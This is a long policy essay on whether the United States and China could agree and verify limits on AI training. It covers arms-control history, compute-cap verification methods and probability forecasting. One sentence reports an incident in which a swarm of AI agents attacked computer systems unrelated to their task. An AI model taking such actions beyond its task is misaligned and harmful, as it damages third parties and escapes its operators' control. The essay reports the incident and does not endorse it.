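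Even if Gray is right about when states sign agreements, those agreements may still be useful, because relations can worsen while a treaty is in force. The United States and Russia were getting on fairly well when they signed New START, and Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's limits after invading Ukraine.

### How the explanations handle the INF Treaty

The Soviet leadership changed repeatedly during the negotiations. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who succeeded Chernenko, replaced the long-serving foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with Eduard Shevardnadze. In 1987 he dismissed the defence minister after a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square.

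Reagan was in political trouble too. In late 1986 his party lost control of the Senate, and the Iran–Contra scandal broke over secret arms sales to Iran. A Soviet memo that December described him as in a "serious position" at home. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether this would make him more willing to compromise, though she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce.

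The best evidence for her theory is a meeting in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, three months before the treaty was signed. Reagan's senior officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. They went ahead despite their doubts. The treaty included intrusive inspections, as the theory predicts for rivals who had expected cheating.

The earlier leadership changes are harder for the theory to explain. The talks collapsed under Andropov and did not recover under Chernenko. Vaynman argues that Gorbachev's arrival was different, and Gorbachev did change people and policies more widely. But if only some new leaders create enough uncertainty, researchers need a way to identify them without knowing whether a treaty followed. Otherwise, Gorbachev's own views are a simpler explanation.

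The ratification explanation accounts for the Senate's vote of 93 to 5, in which 91% of the Republicans who voted supported a treaty signed by Reagan, a well-known hawk. It doesn't explain the treaty's timing, because Reagan was no less hawkish in 1983.

The search for advantage explains why the treaty appealed to Washington, since the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. Moscow also had more to gain from a treaty once American missiles were in Europe, but Soviet leaders did not sign until four years after the missiles arrived.

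Gray's argument fits the summits of 1985 and 1986, which came before the treaty. It fits the Miami meeting less well, because officials who thought the hostility was over would not have argued about Soviet intentions or needed such strict inspections.

### Evidence that could separate them

Much of the INF evidence fits several explanations because, within a few years, a reformer took power in Moscow, relations improved and a hawk governed in Washington. Other observations would better distinguish between the explanations.

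| Observation | Explanation it supports | Explanation it counts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements become more likely after any change of leader, including the arrival of hardliners | Upheaval | Gray's paradox |
| Agreements become more likely only after relations have clearly improved | Gray's paradox | Upheaval |
| Doves' treaties come with larger increases in other weapons than hawks' treaties do | Ratification premium | None of the others |
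| Talks fail although both governments privately believe they could detect cheating | Advantage, or domestic opposition | Monitoring |

Begin's election appears to support the upheaval explanation over Gray's paradox, but it also fits the idea that hawks can win support for concessions more easily. A better test would be cases in which a new, untried dove faces a hostile rival. If agreements became more likely in those cases too, the hawk's advantage at home could not explain the increase.

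The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran comes close to that test. Hassan Rouhani had won Iran's presidency in 2013 promising better relations with the West, and Obama was already in office. The two governments reached a closely monitored agreement, as Vaynman's theory predicts. Obama kept it out of the Senate, as Kreps and colleagues would expect of a dove who would have to make large concessions to win ratification. That choice also made the deal easier to abandon, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

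## Whether monitoring AI development would reveal too much

Governments that want to limit AI, and can get an agreement approved at home, will still need a way to check each other's compliance. Much of the research on how to do this concerns a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. To enforce a cap, a monitor would have to find out where specialised AI chips are, what they are running, and whether any country has hidden some.

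Two reports give different impressions of how soon countries could verify agreements on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries could not verify rules on data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that countries with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon.

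The difference is largely about secrecy. Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors into data centres where the technology is not ready. Harack and colleagues want methods that even armies and intelligence agencies could accept, most of which do not exist yet.

### How the size of the cap changes the problem

Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which cap that number. One sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest.

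The table shows how long a violator would need to reach each cap, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, runs at roughly that rate in training.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
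| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A country would need close to 100,000 chips to break the highest cap within a year, but fewer than 100, which fit in a shipping container, to break the lowest.

Any cap also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. If they cut the requirement by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to restrict the same abilities, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

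### What countries could see without help

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about hardware. Satellite images belong to the first group. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The main clue is the cooling equipment, which at that size would look too large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning.

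The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but AI data centres are also hard to tell from other kinds in satellite images, and a government could disguise a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think monitors could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

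Electricity use can also reveal a large data centre. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, and satellites can photograph the power lines. The draft suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of power and a government could secretly convert one. Utility records would show more than satellite images, but a foreign government would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get them. Small sites would be hard to spot even in the records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips.

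Sales records can show how many chips are missing. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of that million would be 10,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in a month.

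None of these methods shows what a chip is doing. Spies may sometimes find out, but Harack and colleagues doubt they could do so reliably for every data centre in a rival country. So a closed deal, which relies only on unilateral monitoring, could not enforce a cap on training. It might limit the number of very large data centres, much as SALT I limited missile silos, which satellites could count.

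### Counting chips at declared sites

If governments cooperated, monitors could start by counting chips. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would check the chips' serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of this would take less than a year to set up. Tracking new chips should be easier than finding old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a secret factory could not make them today.

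These inspections would reveal where a country's chips are and how many it has. For commercial data centres, that is often not much of a secret. Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that house about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Armed forces have more to lose, because if they come to depend on AI, a list of their data centres would help an enemy choose targets for missiles or cyberattacks.

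Exempting military sites would protect those secrets but create an obvious place to cheat. Chips could instead report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer takes shows roughly where the chip is, which may be enough to confirm that it is in the right country without helping anyone to bomb it. Harack and colleagues also suggest, as a subject for research, putting chips in sealed containers that monitors inspect once and then watch remotely while the armed forces move them to undisclosed places.

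### Checking what the chips are running

Inspectors who checked the work itself could learn much more. The code can reveal a model's weights and design. Scher and Thiergart think these could one day be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. The computers may also hold customers' data and military work.

Theft is a greater danger with AI models than it was with missiles. A Soviet inspector who learned how an American missile worked would still have had to build one, whereas an inspector who copied a model's weights would have a working model. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a portable drive. Inspections under an agreement meant to stop a rival from training a powerful model could therefore let the rival steal one. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections would then greatly improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, which would make a deal impossible.

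Switching the chips off would protect secrets best. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was drawing no power without seeing any code, so they would learn only its location and size. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. That would also stop the permitted uses of AI, so governments would pay a high economic price for secrecy.

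Scher and Thiergart find a less costly method promising, which is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users in text send out little more than the answers. A data centre could group its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would need to check the cables and watch them with cameras, but would not need to see any code.

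Whether this works depends on the cap. At the speed assumed above, a pod of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations alone in 226 days but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵. Faster chips would require smaller pods. The slow connections would also hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. Developers might also find ways to train models over slow connections.

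Monitors could instead measure how much power the chips use and infer what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart think a government could evade such a test, for example by making training look like ordinary use and accepting that it would run 20% slower. An inspector could make evasion harder by first reading the code and recording the power use of an approved task for comparison, but this would reveal the code to the inspector.

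### How a check could hide the details

The most ambitious proposals would let monitors check the work without seeing it. The method that Harack and colleagues describe could enforce a cap as follows:

1. Equipment in a company's data centre turns the code and data for each piece of work into a commitment, a short string of characters. Nobody can work out the data from the string, and the company can't later produce different data that matches it.
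2. The company gives the strings to the monitors and keeps everything else.
3. The monitors pick some pieces of work at random.
4. The company sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the originals match the strings, re-run part of the work and count the operations.
5. The monitors learn only whether the company described its work truthfully and stayed within the cap.

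The lower the cap, the more of a company's computing work monitors would have to check. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take up about 79% of their capacity for a year, so monitors could rule one out by confirming what just over a fifth of that capacity was used for. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take up 0.8%, so the company would have to account for more than 99%.

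But the monitors would not have to re-run all of that work. If a fraction f of the work is part of a disguised training run and the monitors check n equal pieces at random, their chance of picking at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Re-running two pieces gives a 96% chance for the larger run, and re-running about 375 gives a 95% chance for the smaller one. If the company divided its year's work into a million pieces, the monitors would need to re-run less than 0.04% of it.

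This calculation assumes that re-running always exposes a false description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists reliable detection as an unsolved problem, because a company could design fake code and data to pass a partial re-run.

The equipment is also hard to trust. Some AI chips have security features that could produce the commitments, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these features could resist a determined government with physical access to the chips. No one can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices on the network, which could be simple enough for both countries to inspect or build together. Kowitt and colleagues made their warhead detector from simple parts for the same reason.

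Spies could target the neutral data centre, since it would receive some of the most valuable code in both countries. It would handle only the work that monitors selected, but even one piece of that work might include a model's complete weights.

Some experts are more optimistic about the mathematics. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs help monitors check declared work, but proving that one training run stayed within the cap does not prove that there were no others. To rule out other runs, monitors must know about nearly all the chips, because a chip in an undeclared building produces no cryptographic commitments for them to check.

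### What is ready and what would take years

The table compares the main methods. The times assume that somebody funds the work and that governments cooperate.

| Method | What a rival could learn | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Locations and rough size of large sites | Available now |
| Inspections and cameras at declared sites | Exact locations and number of chips | Mostly under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
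| Limits on connections between chips | Layout of the network | Short, since existing equipment needs only minor changes (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Chips that report their location | Approximate locations | 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A secure processor sealed in beside each chip | Whatever both sides program it to report | 1–2 years to develop and about a year to produce and install (Scher and Thiergart) |
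| New AI chips with similar security built in | Whatever both sides program them to report | 3–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Commitments and a neutral data centre | Ideally, only whether the country complied | A few years of intense work (Harack and colleagues) |

The RAND paper adds whistleblower protections and staff interviews, two methods that need little preparation. Large training projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. But nobody knows how well this would work in a country that punishes leaks, and employees who can report violations could also reveal trade secrets.

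The reports disagree about devices that monitor chips from outside. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design and install them in as little as several months of focused effort. The RAND paper gives no timetable and says that violators will probably be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Both could be right, since building a device takes less time than making it secure against a foreign government.

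Estimates that verification tools are two years away are best read as two years after governments or companies start to pay for the work. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years. David wrote in December 2026 that the technical tools for verification were still not ready to deploy. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

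The more certainty governments want, the better the methods must be. Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want verification to make a prohibited training run take at least 100 times as long. Panda (2026), however, concludes from nuclear arms control in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Coe and Vaynman's model partly supports Panda, because a moderate chance of detection can deter cheating if the violator would lose a valuable deal. The support is weaker if one successful violation could bring a decisive advantage, as some people expect of advanced AI. Governments that believe this will demand more certainty and therefore more access.

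### Where AI falls on distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is deeply embedded in both sectors. That is a fair description of AI as a whole. The same chip can train a customer-service assistant or a system for planning air strikes, and a single model may be able to do both.

A cap on training avoids part of this problem because it applies to every large run, whatever its purpose. Monitors would have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, but not military training from civilian. The INF Treaty's complete ban on intermediate-range missiles made verification easier for a similar reason.

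Integration also depends on what the agreement limits. AI is spreading through armies and economies, but the largest training runs need many thousands of chips, and private companies own most of the sites that can house that many. An inspector at one of these sites would learn little about a country's submarines or air defences, as Coe and Vaynman would expect of civilian sites. In this respect, very large training runs are more like nuclear power, where inspectors visit a limited number of specialised plants, than like drones or cyber weapons.

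Governments could preserve this advantage by keeping military work out of the largest commercial data centres, and Harack and colleagues advise them not to put AI facilities beside sensitive equipment. But governments may put military work in commercial data centres anyway, since renting space is often cheaper than building another site. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to become closely involved in the main AI projects. If so, by the time rivals are ready to sign an agreement, the sites they would need to inspect may no longer be purely commercial.

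Harack and colleagues point out that inspections reveal nothing new to a rival whose intelligence agencies already know everything the inspectors would see. Companies with poor security therefore have less to lose from inspections. Inspections become riskier as companies get better at protecting their model weights, although the same security measures would also help stop inspectors from stealing anything.

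The trade-off looks manageable for a cap near 10²⁷. The relevant sites are large and mostly commercial, and limits on connections would let inspectors check them without reading code. The main secret inspectors would learn is where any large military data centres are. For a cap near 10²⁴, the trade-off looks severe. To rule out a violation, inspectors would need the right to search almost any building, including military bases and intelligence offices, for a container's worth of chips. American officials decided in the 1980s that they could not accept access close to this, and Iraq refused it in the 1990s.

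Better methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, so an agreement could begin with the first kind of cap and end up needing the second. The best protection against this is probably to register new chips as factories make them, so that inspectors would have fewer missing chips to search for when the cap was lowered.

### Limits on research, deployment and military use

Verifying limits on AI research, the subject of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), would probably reveal more than verifying a cap on training. Some research needs few chips, so monitors would have to watch people instead. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to design and make the chips. Tracking these experts would show a rival whom to recruit or threaten. Harack and colleagues also think monitoring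 them is probably infeasible.

Rules on deployment, meaning how people use a finished model, would require monitors to know about every copy. They would also bring monitors closer to customers' data, since each use involves somebody's questions or documents. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in one data centre and watching it closely. This would not work for a model whose weights are already public.

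Military use is the hardest to monitor. Harack and colleagues rate countries' ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and expect it to remain limited after five years of serious effort. Weapons move around, and inspecting their software could show an enemy how to defeat them. Governments can still make promises that nobody can check. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

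## What the historical rates imply for an AI agreement

Trump and Xi's promise about military decisions is an agreement about AI, but it does not limit what either country may build. A forecaster therefore has to define the outcome before estimating its chances. One suitable question is whether the United States and China will sign, by the end of 2031, about five years away, a written limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a frontier AI model. A signature counts even if the agreement never takes effect and has no verification.

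If the question is whether the two countries will agree on any arms control for AI at all, the answer might already be yes. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and hotlines fit Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control.

### From a starting rate to a forecast

The forecaster next chooses a reference class and starts from its rate. For arms races, that rate could be 7%, an illustrative figure based on an invented count of five agreements in 71 races. Nobody has published the real count.

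Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then adjusts the rate for evidence about the present case:

new odds = starting odds × P(evidence if an agreement is coming) / P(evidence if it is not)

Suppose the two governments have begun regular talks on AI. If 60% of rivals that sign an agreement within five years hold such talks beforehand, and only 20% of other rivals do, then talks are three times as likely when an agreement is coming. A 7% probability of an agreement means odds of 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Multiplying by three gives odds of 0.226, which is a probability of 0.226/1.226, or about 18%.

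The factor of three is a guess, and it is easy to apply it more than once to the same evidence. The dialogue, the incident channel and the promise on military decisions all came out of one series of meetings between the same two leaders. A forecaster who gave each its own factor of three would multiply the odds by 27 and reach a probability of 67%.

The forecast also has to account for unfavourable evidence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. If such a step is half as likely when an agreement is coming as when none is, the combined factor falls to 1.5 and the forecast to 10%.

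Of the 29 agreements since 1945 in Budlong's study, 12 had verification. If the same share applied to AI, an 18% chance of any agreement would mean about an 8% chance of a verified one.

### Why a rate per race is not a rate per year

The 7% is the chance of an agreement over a whole race. If races last five years on average, that is about 1.4% a year. Mistaking the 7% for an annual rate would put the chance over five years at 30%. Applying it unchanged to a two-year deadline would also give too high an estimate, since the chance over two years is about 3%.

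If a share r of cases produce an agreement over an average length of L years, the chance within t years is roughly:

1 − (1 − r)^(t/L)

The table applies this to four reference classes and then multiplies the odds by three. The race length in the first row and the 0.8% in the last are assumptions. Huntington's list of races without a war has four successes here instead of three, because success only requires that rivals sign a limit, and the American and Soviet race had produced SALT I even though it had not ended by 1985.

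| Reference class | Share with an agreement | Average length | Chance within five years | After the factor of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms races (invented count) | 7% | 5 years | 7% | 18% |
| Huntington's races without a war | 4 of 8 (50%) | 19 years | 17% | 38% |
| Technologies in the dead zone | 1 of 5 (20%) | 63 years | 2% | 5% |
| Rival pairs signing a treaty that limits weapons | 0.8% | 1 year | 4% | 11% |

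The dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe place AI, has a higher success rate than arms races do, but a lower one after allowing for time, because it took decades to produce one agreement. Its time-adjusted rate of 2% may be too low, since for much of that period nobody was trying to limit those technologies. The figure for Huntington's races is probably too high, since none of them ended in war.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an agreement is the same every year. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for about 26 years before they capped their missile launchers, so the chance may be lower early in a race than later.

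Of the proposed agreements on Kreps's list, 60% took effect, which would give 82% after the same adjustment. The list is not yet a relevant comparison, because the two governments are talking but neither has formally proposed a specific cap. Using it because of the talks would also count them twice, since the factor of three already reflects them. If Washington or Beijing formally offered the other a specific cap, the list would become relevant, and the forecast should rise sharply.

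### Whether AI belongs with past arms races

Private companies do much of the racing in AI, so a count of arms races based on military budgets could miss it, or could include a race in ships and missiles that has nothing to do with AI.

Because companies train the models, an AI agreement would also require governments to restrain them, whereas a government that wanted to end a naval race could order fewer ships. The companies are competing with each other as well as with foreign rivals, and some of them would resist limits on training.

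Countries give up more when they limit a technology that has civilian uses. Battleships earned no money, so a naval treaty saved both sides the expense of building them. A limit on frontier training could delay products and research that both countries want. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A government that believes this would give up more by accepting a cap than the great powers did by building fewer battleships, although existing models would stay in use.

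The risk of losing control of AI could make agreement easier. In the earlier example of tacit bargaining, a state got 5 if it built weapons alone, 3 if both sides held back, 0 if both built and −2 if only its rival built. Suppose that frontier training has a 20% chance of causing a loss of control, whether one side trains or both do, and that a loss of control would lower each side's payoff by 20. Training by either side or both would then lower each side's expected payoff by 4.

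| | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | −6 |
| Train | 1 | −4 |

A state now does better to hold back if its rival does, so in that case it has no temptation to cheat. But it still does better to train if its rival trains. Agreement would depend on whether each side could reassure the other that it will hold back, which is easier than removing a temptation to cheat but can still fail.

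Both governments would have to believe in the danger. In this example, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% still prefers to train alone, whatever its rival thinks. Few past arms races involved this kind of danger, since weapons such as battleships did not threaten the country that built them.

The cost to civilian industry is a reason to start with a lower rate than past races suggest, and the shared danger is a reason to start with a higher one. Nobody can yet say which matters more, and that uncertainty justifies giving a wide range but not discarding the historical record.

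### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this difference to the countries' aims, with China treating the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship and the United States treating them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

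Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva talks modest. Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American government changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two countries then went more than two years without official talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the number of incidents involving frontier systems.

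Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The analyst Paul Triolo did not expect the talks planned for September to solve any major problems, but thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). A cap on training would need such a definition.

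The American and Chinese governments have differed even over what to call the technology. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese government's statement still called it AI, as the two texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Otherwise the statements match closely, and both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents.

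In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in Miami in mid-December.

This is much more contact than in 2025, but none of these steps limits what either country may train. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. As the Geneva channel showed, rivals can also hold talks without getting close to a limit. If 40% of rivals that never sign hold such talks, instead of the 20% assumed above, the talks alone would raise the forecast only from 7% to 10%.

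### Domestic rules and company pauses

Most of the recent calls for a slowdown concern what companies or a single government should do, so they would not count as an agreement between rivals even if everyone adopted them.

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to proposing a limit for Washington and Beijing to sign. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools might make a limit possible later, but the letter did not propose a particular one.

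Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described three steps. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the last step would produce an agreement between rival governments, and Amodei qualified it: "to the extent this is possible".

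In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the most advanced development. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

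Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call, but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The delay is weak evidence about whether a treaty is coming, because a company might pause for its own reasons either way. It is also not a clear case of tacit bargaining between the two countries, since it set no condition for China to meet.

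Legislation could matter more, because an American law requiring embedded evaluators would give the US government a way to keep a promise to China. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and regards them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. But China would have little reason to trust evaluators who answered only to American companies or officials, so the two governments would still have to negotiate what each could check.

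### The case for expecting no agreement

Sceptics can point out that both governments may value a lead in AI more than a limit. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and wants to keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks coordination with China. Bessent likewise said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Export controls let Washington slow China without accepting any limit on its own AI, and Beijing might demand their removal in return for accepting a cap.

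The strength of this objection depends on what a country would gain from a lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

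James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House collection, doubts that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or block its retaliation. If he is right, neither side could safely conquer the other after winning the race, so a state would gain less by cheating on an agreement. But Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thinks a lead would be decisive will be just as reluctant to give one up as a government that is right.

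Negotiating an AI agreement may also take too long. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the big AI companies' software. The START I talks took nine years. If the computing power needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year, as assumed earlier, a model that needed 243 times the proposed cap when talks began would fit under it after five years. Rivals can move faster by skipping the negotiations, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991, but they then go without inspections.

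Some scholars also question whether slowing down is desirable. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period comes before general AI arrives, when rivals can't tell what the others can do, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the race is the danger because it rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety. A government persuaded by Kreps would have no reason to sign a cap, even one it could verify perfectly.

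Weak trust makes each of these obstacles harder to overcome. The agreement on incidents is about ten weeks old, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether either would use the channel to report its own embarrassing failures.

### When both sides fear the outcome

The opposing case is that agreements are rare on average but cluster where rivals fear the same disaster. In the best example, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, then signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and the partial test ban that August. An estimate based on the average rate across all years would have been far too low for 1963.

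A serious AI incident might have a similar effect. Amodei's September essay was partly a response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. An incident on that scale would harm both countries, whichever had built the agents.

However, the agreements of 1963 did not limit the number of missiles, and the Soviet Union built many more before SALT I. Fear of war was also common in years when the superpowers signed no arms agreements. To show that fear makes agreement more likely, researchers would have to measure it in those years too, not only before treaties.

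The example is therefore a reason to raise the estimated chance of crisis measures more than that of a cap. Like the superpowers, the two countries have so far set up a channel for incidents before any limit on what they build.

### The agreements that the record favours

When rivals have limited their main weapons, they have usually left something important unrestricted. The Washington treaty capped battleships but did not limit the number of cruisers, the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. An AI agreement is more likely if it covers a few things that outsiders can count, such as very large data centres, and leaves smaller sites and most uses of AI unrestricted.

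Narrow promises about how AI is used are even more likely, because countries give up little by making them and don't need inspectors. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests that the United States and China identify red lines they can both accept. Such a promise would extend what Biden and Xi said in Lima, but it would have no effect on AI training.

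A forecaster could reasonably rank more exchanges about testing and incidents as the most likely outcome, followed by advance notice of very large training runs, and then a high cap that each side checks mainly by counting chips and data centres. A low cap or a complete halt to frontier training should rank last, because both countries would have to give up the most and inspectors would have to search for small sites.

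The most likely agreements would also do the least to slow the race. Under a high cap on training, companies could put more effort into algorithms, or into improving smaller models after training. Forecasters should therefore give a much higher probability to some agreement on AI than to one that substantially slows its development.
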